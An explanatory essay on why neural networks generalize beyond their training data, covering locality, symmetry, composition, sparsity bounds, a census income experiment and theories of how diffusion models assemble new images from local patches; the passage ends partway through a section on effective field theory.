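# What the Structure of Data Predicts About AI Behavior Beyond the Training Distribution

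## Three kinds of structure and five kinds of unfamiliar input

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs a little closer to the right ones, so programmers do not write rules for the task. Such networks label photographs, forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and write text. They also often do well on inputs that were not among the examples, and researchers in the theory of deep learning, the study of networks with many layers, still argue about why.

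One explanation for why networks can handle unfamiliar inputs is based more on the structure of the world that produced the data than on the network itself. Nearby things affect each other more than distant ones, the same laws hold in different places, and complicated objects consist of simpler parts that also appear elsewhere. A network that exploits these regularities can be right about an input that no training example matches as a whole. If this explanation is correct, it should also let us predict, before testing, which unfamiliar inputs a network will handle and which it will get wrong.

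An input is unfamiliar relative to a model's training distribution, which is the range of inputs its training examples came from, along with how often each occurs. For a network that learns to name animals from holiday photographs, this distribution includes many dogs in daylight, a few camels, and no X-rays. An X-ray of a dog is out of distribution for that network because such an input is very rare or impossible in the training distribution.

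Knowing only that an input is "out of distribution" helps very little in predicting how a model will behave. On the usual geometric definition, a new point is "inside the data" if it is a weighted average of training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued from theory and experiment that this almost surely never happens in a dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. A color photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 dimensions, so practically every new photograph of a dog is outside the data in this sense, yet networks still label it correctly. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the related problem that, for systems that learn from rewards, "out of distribution" does not specify whether the starting situation, the observations, the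 dynamics or the reward has changed. Predicting behavior therefore requires knowing how the new input differs, and describing that difference requires names for the structure the input keeps or loses.

### Locality, symmetry and composition

Locality means that what happens at one place or time depends mainly on what is near it. A cup of coffee that tips over wets the papers beside it but not those in the next room. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) describes the principle "that things directly affect only what is in their immediate vicinity" as one of the deepest in physics. Distant things still have effects, but only through whatever lies between.

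A symmetry is a change, such as moving or rotating something, that leaves the governing rule the same. For example, a kettle boils the same way on the left of the stove as on the right. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021), a book-length treatment of network design based on symmetry, distinguishes two ways a model can respect a symmetry. A model is invariant if its output stays the same when the input is changed in this way. If a cat is moved across a photograph, the label should still be "cat". A model is equivariant if its output changes in the matching way, so a program that traces the cat's outline should move the outline by the same distance.

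Composition is the building of complex things from simpler parts that recur in other combinations. English spells all its words with 26 letters.

The explanation has two steps, and the first is that the data have far less freedom than they seem to. Lin and colleagues consider million-pixel grayscale images with 256 shades per pixel. There are 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> such images, so an arbitrary assignment of cat probabilities to them would need a list of that length, while the universe has only about 10<sup>78</sup> atoms. Real cat probabilities are far from arbitrary. To show how much each regularity shrinks a problem, Lin and colleagues use a row of *n* air-pressure readings from a microphone. If the readings interact at most in pairs, describing their statistics takes (*n*+1)(*n*+2)/2 numbers, or about half a million for a thousand readings. If only neighbors interact, the count grows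 in proportion to *n*, and a thousand readings take a few thousand numbers. If the same interactions also hold at every moment, three numbers are enough, however long the recording.

A network benefits from regularity in data only if it can use it, and that ability can come from its design or its training. A convolutional neural network, a standard design for images, slides small filters across the whole picture and so applies the same local computation everywhere. A network of more general design may still arrive at a local or equivariant solution during training because that solution fits the data. For composition, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, proved bounds on how many units a network needs when its layers mirror the way the parts of a problem fit together. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the results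 in pairs, and so on. If the function is smooth (two continuous derivatives) and the worst-case error is one tenth, their formulas give on the order of 70 units for a deep network with the same pairing. A network with one hidden layer cannot reflect the pairing, and its guarantee requires on the order of 10,000 units. Both figures leave out constant factors. The large saving comes from the locality of the parts, and reusing the same filter in many places adds a smaller one.

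These theorems concern what a network can represent, not whether training finds such a representation. *Position* (2025) extends the composition argument to every function that a computer can compute efficiently, but concedes that understanding of the training question is "comparatively underdeveloped".

### A rule with 512 cases

Suppose a rule turns each black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels into a new one. Each new pixel depends only on the 3 by 3 neighborhood around the same spot in the old image, and in the same way everywhere. Anything beyond the edge counts as white. Conway's Game of Life has a rule of this type. A cell with exactly two live neighbors keeps its state, a cell with exactly three is alive at the next step, and any other cell is dead.

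An image has 1,024 pixels, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible images, a number with 309 digits. A neighborhood has nine pixels, so there are only 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible neighborhoods. A learner that treats every position alike, looks only at neighborhoods, and has the correct output for all 512 is right on all 2<sup>1024</sup> images. Ten images of random dots almost surely contain all 512 neighborhoods. Without locality and symmetry, the same ten images would determine the correct output only for themselves.

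Gilpin (2018) ran this experiment in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*. He drew random rules from the roughly 10<sup>154</sup> possible for 3 by 3 neighborhoods, trained convolutional networks on images before and after one step, and tested them on new images. After rounding, every network scored 100%. Gilpin cautions against reading much into this score, because the training images contained all 512 neighborhoods and training stopped only when the networks were perfect on a separate check. The test images only arranged the same neighborhoods in new ways. His wide networks learned every rule he tried, but narrow ones did not do so reliably. A simple local rule can be hard to learn in practice, as the title of *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) indicates.

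Now suppose that only 400 of the 512 neighborhoods occur in training, perhaps because the training images show large solid shapes and the missing neighborhoods are speckled. Each of the other 112 could lead to black or white, so 2<sup>112</sup> different rules, about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>, agree with every training example. The learner is still right about every pixel in new pictures that contain only those 400 neighborhoods, but in an image of random dots, about a fifth of the pixels have neighborhoods that never occurred in training.

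Something other than the data has to fill that gap. Gilpin points out that nothing can predict the missing outputs of an arbitrary rule, but a network trained mainly on rules of one type could carry an expectation over to them. In the Game of Life, for example, the output depends only on the state of the center cell and the number of live neighbors. That makes 18 cases, and 400 neighborhoods would usually cover most or all of them. A learner biased toward counting neighbors would therefore fill in most of the 112 missing outputs, correctly if the true rule counts neighbors and often wrongly if it does not.

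### Five ways to be unfamiliar

New inputs differ in which regularities they preserve, and the explanation predicts a different result for each kind.

| Kind of new input | What is new about it | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along a symmetry | A known input, moved, rotated or otherwise changed by a symmetry | A cat in a corner of the photograph where no training cat sat | Success |
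| Recombination | Familiar parts or properties in an unfamiliar combination | A red teapot, after red cups and blue teapots | Success |
| Irrelevant change | Only features on which the right answer does not depend | The same cat in front of new wallpaper | Success |
| Extrapolation in size | A quantity that matters lies outside the range seen in training | Braking distance at 120 km/h, after data up to 60 km/h | No promise |
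| Broken regularity | A relation that always held in training no longer holds | A camel on grass, after camels only in deserts | Failure |

In the pixel world, moving a shape to a new corner creates no new neighborhoods, and neither does arranging old neighborhoods into a new picture. Changing distant pixels does not affect the output at a given pixel. In all three cases, a network that uses the structure computes its answer from pieces that training already covered. A 64 by 64 image also counts as a recombination, even though it is larger than any training image, because the rule does not depend on image size.

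Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, but locality, symmetry and composition do not determine how a curve continues past the last data point. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem in plain feedforward networks with the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged. Outside the training range, these networks' predictions turn into straight lines almost at once. Xu and colleagues proved this for an idealized two-layer network and saw it in experiments across many depths and widths. The networks therefore missed quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. In the braking example, a network that continued along the slope it had reached at 60 km/h would give three quarters of the true distance at 120. Extrapolation worked when the true function was linear and the training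 data covered all directions, or when the designer had built the right nonlinearity into the network. The table entry is "No promise" because success depends on a match between the network and the true function that the three regularities do not supply.

Camels and grass are both familiar, so a camel on grass could count as a recombination, which would reverse the prediction. The classification depends on whether the training data varied the parts independently. If camels appeared on several backgrounds, and other animals appeared in deserts, then sand is a poor guide to the label and training pushes the network to treat animal and background separately. If sand and camels always appeared together, training doesn't penalize a network for relying on the sand, and Xu and colleagues give this as a reason why such coincidences hurt extrapolation. Choosing a row of the table forecasts the network's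 answer only if the choice is made before the test, which can be done by inspecting the training data.

The usual statistical terms do not distinguish the rows of the table. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, separates covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the rule from input to answer stays fixed, from semantic shift, in which that rule changes. Every row of the table can be a covariate shift, because the rule can stay fixed when the input is unfamiliar, just as a camel on grass is still a camel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists further types, such as a change in the proportions of subgroups, and states that success outside the training distribution always depends on some relation between the training and deployment environments. The rows of the table are candidates for that relation.

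### Structure in the world, in the data and in the network

So far, "structure" has referred to regularities in the world, in a particular dataset, and in what a network computes. The predictions of success assume that these three kinds of structure agree, but the three can differ in several ways.

A coffee mug is the same object upside down, but photographs mostly show mugs upright, while baseballs appear in any orientation. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025), which uses this pair of examples, introduces a way to measure how unevenly orientations are distributed in a dataset, by training a small network to tell the original data from randomly rotated copies. If all orientations are equally common, no classifier can beat 50% accuracy, and the closer its accuracy comes to 100%, the more uneven the orientations are. They were far from uniform in four standard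 collections of molecules, materials and three-dimensional shapes. Training on such data does little to teach rotation symmetry to a network that lacks it by design, even where the symmetry holds in nature, so an upside-down mug falls outside what the network has learned.

The network can also have a symmetry that the task lacks. Bronstein and colleagues compare microscope slides of tissue, where mirroring an image doesn't change what it shows, with road signs, where a reflection can change the meaning. A network that is invariant under reflection gives the same answer for a left-turn arrow and a right-turn arrow, whatever its training data.

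Data may not preserve the locality of the world it describes. Lin and colleagues warn that an arbitrary transformation of local variables usually gives non-local ones. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the scenes would still have local structure, but a network that looked for patterns among adjacent pixels would find very few. The source of structure in text is less clear. Poggio and colleagues suggest that limited wiring in the brain's cortex may impose compositionality on language and speech, in which case the regularity in the data comes from the speakers rather than from physics.

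Researchers can agree that a regularity exists but dispute its source. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) predicts the individual outputs of certain image generators by assuming that the networks are local and equivariant. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* attributes the locality to the images, and *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that neither the data nor locality alone accounts for the results. The source matters for forecasting because a property that comes from the network's design stays when the data change, while one learned from the data may not.

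Three testable claims follow. First, networks should succeed and fail on new inputs according to the table, and a network with the right structure that fails on plain recombinations would count against the explanation. Second, if the structure lies in the world, separately trained networks should arrive at similar representations (the patterns of internal activity by which a network encodes its inputs), even when their designs and data differ. Third, when a network respects a symmetry that the task does not have, its mistakes should be the answers that would be right if the symmetry held.

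## Why training data alone do not settle what a model does on new inputs

In the pixel world with 400 known neighborhoods, 2<sup>112</sup> rules fit every training image. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty in a 1955 book, where he asked why we expect the next emerald to be green. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry gives the example of a gemologist's notebook in which every record of a green emerald could equally be a record of a grue one. The notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree, but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first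 examined after *t* will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a machine-learning version of the puzzle. Suppose every photo in a training set of cats and dogs has a red pixel in its top-left corner. One rule labels each photo by the animal it shows. Another rule gives the same label when the corner pixel is red and the opposite label when it is not. Both rules label every training photo correctly, and a million more photos with red corner pixels would not distinguish them, but they disagree on every photo with a blue corner pixel.

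Speech recognizers trained on the same data can perform almost identically on one set of recordings and differ much more on another. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six versions of one speech recognizer, each trained on 460 hours of audio with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the share of wrongly transcribed words varied by only 0.04 percentage points across the six. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points. For a model with a language component four times as large, it varied across three seeds by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. A version's LibriSpeech score also did not predict its Common Voice score, so testing on more audiobooks would not have shown which of the six was best on Common Voice.

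### A preference for rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues propose an answer with three parts. First, the world reaches a learner already divided into features, such as what it sees and what it hears. Second, among the rules that fit the data, the learner should prefer sparse ones, which depend on few features. If "shows a cat" and "corner pixel color" are both features, then "cat" uses one feature and "cat XOR pixel color" uses two, so the learner should prefer "cat". Third, a sparse rule will keep working on a new distribution as long as that distribution matches the training distribution on the features that either the learned rule or the true rule uses, however much the rest of the input changes.

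The theorem behind this says how many examples the learner needs. Suppose the true rule uses at most *k* of *n* features, and the learner finds any rule of the same kind that gets all *m* training examples right. Then it is enough that

*m* ≥ *C* · (*d* + *k* log *n*)/*ε* · log(1/(*δε*)).

- *ε* is the error rate that we are willing to accept on new inputs.
- *δ* is the probability, over the random draw of training examples, that the guarantee fails.
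- *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the rules allowed on *k* chosen features, which is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. If all rules on *k* yes/no features are allowed, *d* is 2<sup>*k*</sup>.
- *C* is a constant that does not depend on the problem.

Ignoring the constant and the last logarithm, the number of training examples needed is (*d* + *k* log *n*)/*ε*. The *k* log *n* term comes from not knowing which features matter, since there are at most *n*<sup>*k*</sup> ways to choose them. It grows slowly with *n*. With *k* = 3, going from 1,000 features to 1,000,000 raises it from about 21 to about 41 (using natural logarithms).

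The older half of the proof concerns new inputs from the training distribution, and Aaronson's earlier essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a short version for a finite list of rules. If each rule uses three of 1,000 yes/no features, there are about 166 million ways to choose the features and 256 possible rules for each choice, or about 42.5 billion rules in all. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs gets 2,908 independent examples all right with a probability below 0.99<sup>2,908</sup>, or about 2 in 10 trillion. Multiplying that by 42.5 billion shows that the chance that any such rule gets them all right is still under 1%. With a million features, the same guarantee requires 4,981 examples.

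The new half extends this guarantee to a different distribution. Let *A* be the set of at most 2*k* features that the learned rule or the true rule uses. Whether the two rules disagree on an input depends only on the values of the features in *A*. If those values occur with the same joint frequencies in testing as in training, then the two rules disagree equally often in both. They disagree on at most a fraction *ε* of training inputs, so the same bound holds for test inputs.

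The new distribution has to match the old one on the features the learned rule depends on, as well as on the features of the true rule, which determine the right answer. Suppose cats are exactly as common in the new photos as in the old ones, so the one feature in the true rule has the same distribution as before, but all the corner pixels are now blue instead of red. A learner that ended up with "cat XOR pixel color" then gets every new photo wrong.

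The bound holds at once for every rule that fits the training data, so the learner does not need to be given the true rule's features in advance. But the test distributions on which a rule is safe depend on the rule, so two learners that fit the same photos can be safe on different distributions. For the same reason, the theorem adds little for an ordinary network whose output depends slightly on all 30,000 numbers in a photograph. *A* is then the whole photograph, and the guarantee reduces to the old one, which covers only inputs from the training distribution.

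This argument relies heavily on a preference for sparsity, which cannot decide between equally sparse options. "Camel" and "sand" are one feature each, so if they always occur together in training, sparsity gives a model no reason to use the animal rather than the ground. The same kind of tie existed for a game-playing agent that learned the wrong goal.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) proves that some simple learners favor rules of low degree. If each yes/no input is coded as +1 or −1, any rule can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. "Cat" is then *x*<sub>1</sub>, with degree one, and "cat XOR pixel color" is *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, with degree two. Because *x*<sub>2</sub> is +1 in every training photo, both rules fit the training data. When part of the input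 space is missing from training, these learners arrive at the fitting rule that puts its weight on the lowest possible degrees, which here is "cat". The proofs cover random feature models (networks that train only their last layer) and two kinds of linear network. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) restates the result for random feature models and specifies that it applies to rules that depend on a bounded number of inputs.

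None of these are the networks that people deploy. Low degree also differs from sparsity, since a sum of a hundred features has degree one. And the bias helps only if it matches the true rule. If the true rule were *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, the same learners would still pick *x*<sub>1</sub> and be wrong on every photo with a blue corner.

### Predicting incomes in Texas from data on California

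Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey, predicting whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Their data covered 81,451 people in California and 58,797 in Texas, all working in one of the 30 occupations most common in the California data. They trained on a random 80% of the Californians and tested on the other 20% and all the Texans. After they turned categories such as occupation into yes/no columns, the data had 711 columns. Only 287 of these came from the ten features in the standard version of the task, and the rest were included as possible distractions.

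The model was logistic regression, which multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it with an *L*<sub>1</sub> penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. A weaker penalty leaves more columns in use. They tried 17 penalty strengths and averaged the scores over five random splits of the California data. The scores below show balanced accuracy for six of those strengths. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on people above the threshold and the accuracy on people below it.

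| Columns in use (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns. The models with 311 and 702 columns differed by a tenth of a point on held-out Californians but by nine points in Texas. Someone with only the California data would have had almost no basis for choosing between them, except a prior preference for the sparser one.

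Aaronson and colleagues report only an association between sparsity and performance in the new state, because they compared the two states one column at a time and could not check the theorem's condition on joint frequencies.

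## Image generators: new pictures made from local patches

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes data, most often pictures, by removing noise. It starts with an image of random static and cleans it in many small steps until it becomes a picture of, say, a shoe. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli of Stanford derived formulas that predict the finished picture pixel by pixel from the training images and the starting static, without training a network. The formulas assume only locality and translation symmetry, apart from one quantity measured on the trained network. Because they predict each pixel from so few assumptions, they test the explanation much more closely than a score on a set of labels could.

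### Adding noise and removing it

Training multiplies every pixel value of a clean picture by √*a* and adds random noise multiplied by √(1 − *a*), where *a* is between 0 and 1. At *a* = 1 the picture is unchanged, at *a* = 0 only noise remains, and at *a* = 0.5 both are multiplied by about 0.71. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and learns to estimate the added noise. Subtracting the estimated noise and rescaling the result gives an estimate of the clean picture.

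A network that estimates noise well has also learned the score, which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy picture most quickly raises its probability among all pictures at that noise level. By Tweedie's theorem, the score equals the average noise that could have produced the picture, divided by √(1 − *a*) and with its sign reversed.

To generate a picture, the program starts from static, moves it slightly along the score, lowers the noise level and repeats. Kamb and Ganguli mainly use a version that adds no further randomness. The starting static then determines the finished picture, so they can give the same static to a formula and to a trained network and compare the results.

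### Why a perfect learner only copies

The training task has an exact best answer. If the training set has 1,000 pictures, any spoiled picture came from one of them, and we can calculate the probability of each. The best estimate of the clean picture is the average of all 1,000, weighted by those probabilities. Each probability is proportional to exp(−*D*/(2(1 − *a*))), where *D* is the sum of squared pixel differences between the spoiled picture and the training picture dimmed by a factor of √*a*.

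If two training pictures have *D* = 2 and *D* = 3, the closer one is 2.7 times as probable as the other when the noise variance 1 − *a* is 0.5, 148 times as probable at 0.1, and about 70 billion times as probable at 0.02. As the noise falls, practically all the weight goes to one training picture. Each step also moves the image toward the picture that currently has the most weight, which increases that weight further. The process ends at an exact copy of a training picture.

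A diffusion model that fully achieved its training goal on a finite dataset could therefore only reproduce that dataset. Trained models do sometimes reproduce training images, but they also make pictures that are very different from all of them. Models must be able to make these new pictures because they fall short of the training goal, and we need to explain why the results are sensible pictures and not garbage.

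In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues compare a trained network with the perfect learner on CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs. They added a little noise to photographs outside the training set and used each model to remove it in a single step. The trained network kept the coarse structure of each photograph, while the perfect learner replaced the photograph with the nearest training image. At low noise, all the network's training inputs lie close to some training picture, so there are none near a new picture. Lukoianov and colleagues call these empty regions "sampling voids". A generator has to pass through one to finish a new picture, so the last stages of generation are out of distribution.

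### Four machines

Kamb and Ganguli then worked out exactly what the best learner would do under each combination of the constraints that convolution imposes. They called each solution a machine.

With no constraint, the result is the perfect learner above, which they call the ideal score machine.

With equivariance alone, the best learner behaves like the perfect learner trained on a larger dataset containing every training picture in every shifted position. A 32 by 32 pixel picture has 1,024 such positions if pixels shifted off one edge reappear on the opposite edge. This learner can only produce shifted copies of training pictures.

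With locality alone, the score at a pixel may depend only on a square patch around that pixel. The solution is

score at *x* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *W*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) · (√*a* · *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) / (1 − *a*)

- *q*(*x*) is the current value of pixel *x*.
- *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the value of the same pixel in training picture *i*.
- *W*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the weight of training picture *i* at this pixel. It follows the same exponential rule as before, except that *D* now compares only the patches around *x*. The weights at each pixel add up to 1.

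Every training picture pulls the pixel toward its own value at that spot, more strongly if its patch there resembles the current one. The perfect learner uses one set of weights for the whole image, while the local machine uses a separate set for each pixel, so a different training picture can have the most influence at each place. The top left corner might become sky from one photograph and the bottom right a wheel from another. But a patch of sky from the top left of a training photograph can only appear at the top left.

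With both constraints, the sum runs over every patch in the training set, regardless of its position, so the sky can appear anywhere in the image. Kamb and Ganguli call the outputs patch mosaics.

If a mosaic has 16 separate patches, and each can come from the same position in any of 1,000 training images, there are 1,000<sup>16</sup>, or 10<sup>48</sup>, possible combinations. If each patch can also come from any of 1,024 positions, there are about 10<sup>96</sup>. These are rough upper bounds, because neighboring patches have to agree. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles down, every pixel in the finished picture equals the center pixel of the training patch that most resembles the patch around that pixel.

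The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The perfect learner can only return those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels and edges that wrap around, the agreement condition becomes a majority rule, in which each pixel must have the color of most pixels in its 3 by 3 neighborhood. A lone black pixel on white breaks the rule. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy it, because every pixel then matches at least six of the nine in its neighborhood. Vertical stripes alone give about 4.9 million different 32 by 32 pictures that satisfy the rule.

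Recombination has a precise meaning here. The parts are patches, and the rule for joining them is that they match where they overlap.

### Do trained networks do this?

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. One was a small ResNet, a stack of convolutional layers with shortcuts between them, in which each output pixel can depend on a region of at most 17 by 17 pixels. The other was a U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, so each output pixel can depend on the whole image. The four datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR10 and CelebA (celebrity faces).

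Convolutional networks usually treat everything outside the picture as zeros, which lets the network detect where the edges are, so Kamb and Ganguli had the equivariant and local machine match edge patches only with edge patches. The only quantity they fitted was the patch width. At each stage of generation, they compared the trained network's estimates with those of machines of different widths and chose the width that matched best. It shrank from a large part of the image at the start to 3 by 3 pixels at the end. They had no method for predicting these widths in advance, so the theory predicts individual pictures only after someone has trained the network and fitted the widths to it.

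They then gave 100 samples of static to each network and its machine. The table shows the median *r*<sup>2</sup> between the two resulting pictures, where 1 means perfect agreement. The baseline is the perfect learner, which always copies.

| Dataset | ResNet, theory | ResNet, baseline | U-Net, theory | U-Net, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
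| CIFAR10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

CIFAR10 is the most impressive row because the theory does well there while copying a training picture does badly. On FashionMNIST, even a copied training picture has an *r*<sup>2</sup> of 0.80 with the U-Net's output, which leaves less for a theory to explain. The match also depends on how many steps the network takes to generate a picture. The figures above use 150 steps for the networks. With 20 steps, agreement for the CIFAR10 U-Net falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

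When Kamb and Ganguli trained the ResNet on MNIST with image edges that wrap around, both the network and the theory produced something closer to a texture of pen strokes than to single digits. The network needs the border to place a digit in the middle of the picture.

The CelebA U-Net is the only entry best matched by the machine with locality alone, which reached 0.90 against 0.85 for the machine with both constraints. Eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, so a pixel's position helps predict its value. The U-Net can detect that position because its receptive field extends to the borders, while the ResNet cannot do this near the center. As a result, the U-Net trained on CelebA lacks translation symmetry, even though the symmetry is built into its filters.

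### Trousers with three legs

Diffusion models are known for drawing hands with too many fingers. The small networks trained on FashionMNIST make the same kind of mistake, including trousers with three legs, shirts with three arms and shoes with two toes. The formulas also make these mistakes when they start from the same static as the networks.

They also explain why trousers can come out with three legs. In roughly the last third of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide. Regions farther apart than that develop independently, so whether one of them turns into a trouser leg cannot depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere. Every patch of a three-legged pair looks like a patch of a normal pair, so a process that preserves only regularities within a patch doesn't enforce the number of legs.

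This explanation suggests that a network with long-range connections should make fewer such mistakes. Attention layers provide those connections by letting every part of an image draw directly on every other part. Kamb and Ganguli compared a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR10, to the equivariant and local machine, using the patch widths they had measured on the ResNet. The median *r*<sup>2</sup> was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying.

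In the largest group of pictures, the network with attention seemed to form a recognizable object from the mosaic, often by smoothing the background and sharpening the foreground. In other cases it returned an incoherent image very close to the mosaic, or a coherent one that looked little like it. A theory that ignores attention still predicts much of the picture correctly, but it fails to predict whether the picture shows an object, which a viewer would care about most.

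### Does the locality come from the network or from the pictures?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolution. Lukoianov and colleagues argue that it comes from the images.

Their argument starts with linear denoisers, in which each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and noise with a variance of 1 is added to both. The best linear estimate of the first pixel's clean value multiplies its own noisy value by 0.37 and its neighbor's by 0.28. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the weights would be 0.5 and 0, so the neighbor is useful only because the two pixels are correlated. If the correlation stays at 0.9 but the noise variance drops to 0.01, the weights become 0.95 and 0.04, because the first pixel's noisy value is already close to its clean value.

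In photographs of varied scenes, nearby pixels correlate strongly and distant ones weakly. The best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter, therefore estimates each pixel from a neighborhood around it, which shrinks as the noise falls. The filter follows from the correlations between pixels in the training set, not from any built-in convolution. It breaks the picture into the patterns along which the training images vary (their principal components) and keeps a fraction λ²/(λ² + σ²) of each one, where λ² is the variance of the pattern and σ² that of the noise.

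Lukoianov and colleagues tested this account on trained networks by measuring their sensitivity, or how much an output pixel changes when an input pixel changes. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar sensitivity patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter. The transformer uses attention, which has no built-in bias toward nearby pixels, so convolution cannot have made it local.

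On CelebA-HQ, a set of centered face images, the patterns were no longer compact. They followed correlations within faces, such as those between the two eyes, and varied with position.

The most direct evidence comes from a new U-Net trained from scratch on altered CIFAR10 images. Each image had a letter W added in the same place, in its own random color. The random colors averaged to zero, so the mean image stayed the same, but the pixels of the W now varied together. Once the noise was weak compared with the added pattern, the network's sensitivity took the shape of the W. The convolutional network had learned a nonlocal pattern because the data contained one.

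They also built a formula that resembles the local machine, but it uses the correlations in the dataset to set the region around each pixel, so it doesn't require measuring a trained network first. The table gives the *r*<sup>2</sup> between each method and a trained U-Net without attention, averaged over 128 samples, as reported in the revised version of the paper.

| Method | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
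|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect learner | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's machine | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the *r*<sup>2</sup> here can fall below zero and the networks and image sizes differ. The data-based formula scores highest of the formulas in every column, but it falls well short of the last row, especially for MNIST, where two separately trained networks agree almost perfectly and the formula explains about half of the variation. Correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture everything the two networks share. Lukoianov and colleagues list the formula's reliance on pairwise correlations as a limitation, along with its assumption that sensitivity is the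 same for every input image.

The W experiment shows that data can override a convolutional network's bias toward compact neighborhoods, but the design still matters. The U-Net could learn the W because its view covers the whole picture, whereas a ResNet limited to 17 by 17 pixels could not have connected points farther apart than that, whatever the data contained. Most plausibly, the design sets an outer limit and the data determine what the network does inside it. This fits Kamb and Ganguli's own results, in which the U-Net's patches shrank during generation although its maximum view never changed, and the ResNet and U-Net behaved differently on the same faces. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) also focuses on the data, using the idea of phases from physics to study when denoisers are local.

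The two accounts lead to different predictions when the data change. Suppose someone trains a generator on chest X-rays, all centered in the same way. If locality comes from convolution, the network should again use compact square patches, and only their width at each stage is unknown. If locality comes from the data, we can compute the correlations before training, and we should expect each point on the left lung to be linked to its counterpart on the right. A transformer should then show the same links.

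They also differ on shifted faces. Suppose a network trained only on centered faces has to clean a noisy face in a corner. An equivariant network should clean it about as well as a centered face. A network that has learned a different sensitivity pattern for each position will apply its eye pattern where eyes appeared in training, and should do worse. Lukoianov and colleagues found that adding translation symmetry to their formula did not improve its match to trained networks. So for datasets with a fixed layout, forecasting from "shift along a symmetry" is riskier than the network's convolutional design suggests.

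### Extensions in 2026, and the distance to large systems

Kamb and Ganguli's formula adds up every patch in the training set for every pixel at every step. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, look for a description that needs only a few numbers. They use a method from physics that starts with every term that could appear in the equation of motion and keeps those that matter over long distances.

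Translation symmetry rules out any term whose strength depends on position. Locality makes it reasonable to expand in spatial derivatives, which compare a point with its immediate surroundings. If the data also look the same after rotating the image or swapping bright and dark, only two terms remain for two-dimensional images early in generation. One spreads values between neighboring points, as heat spreads through metal, and the other is proportional to the cube of the pixel value.

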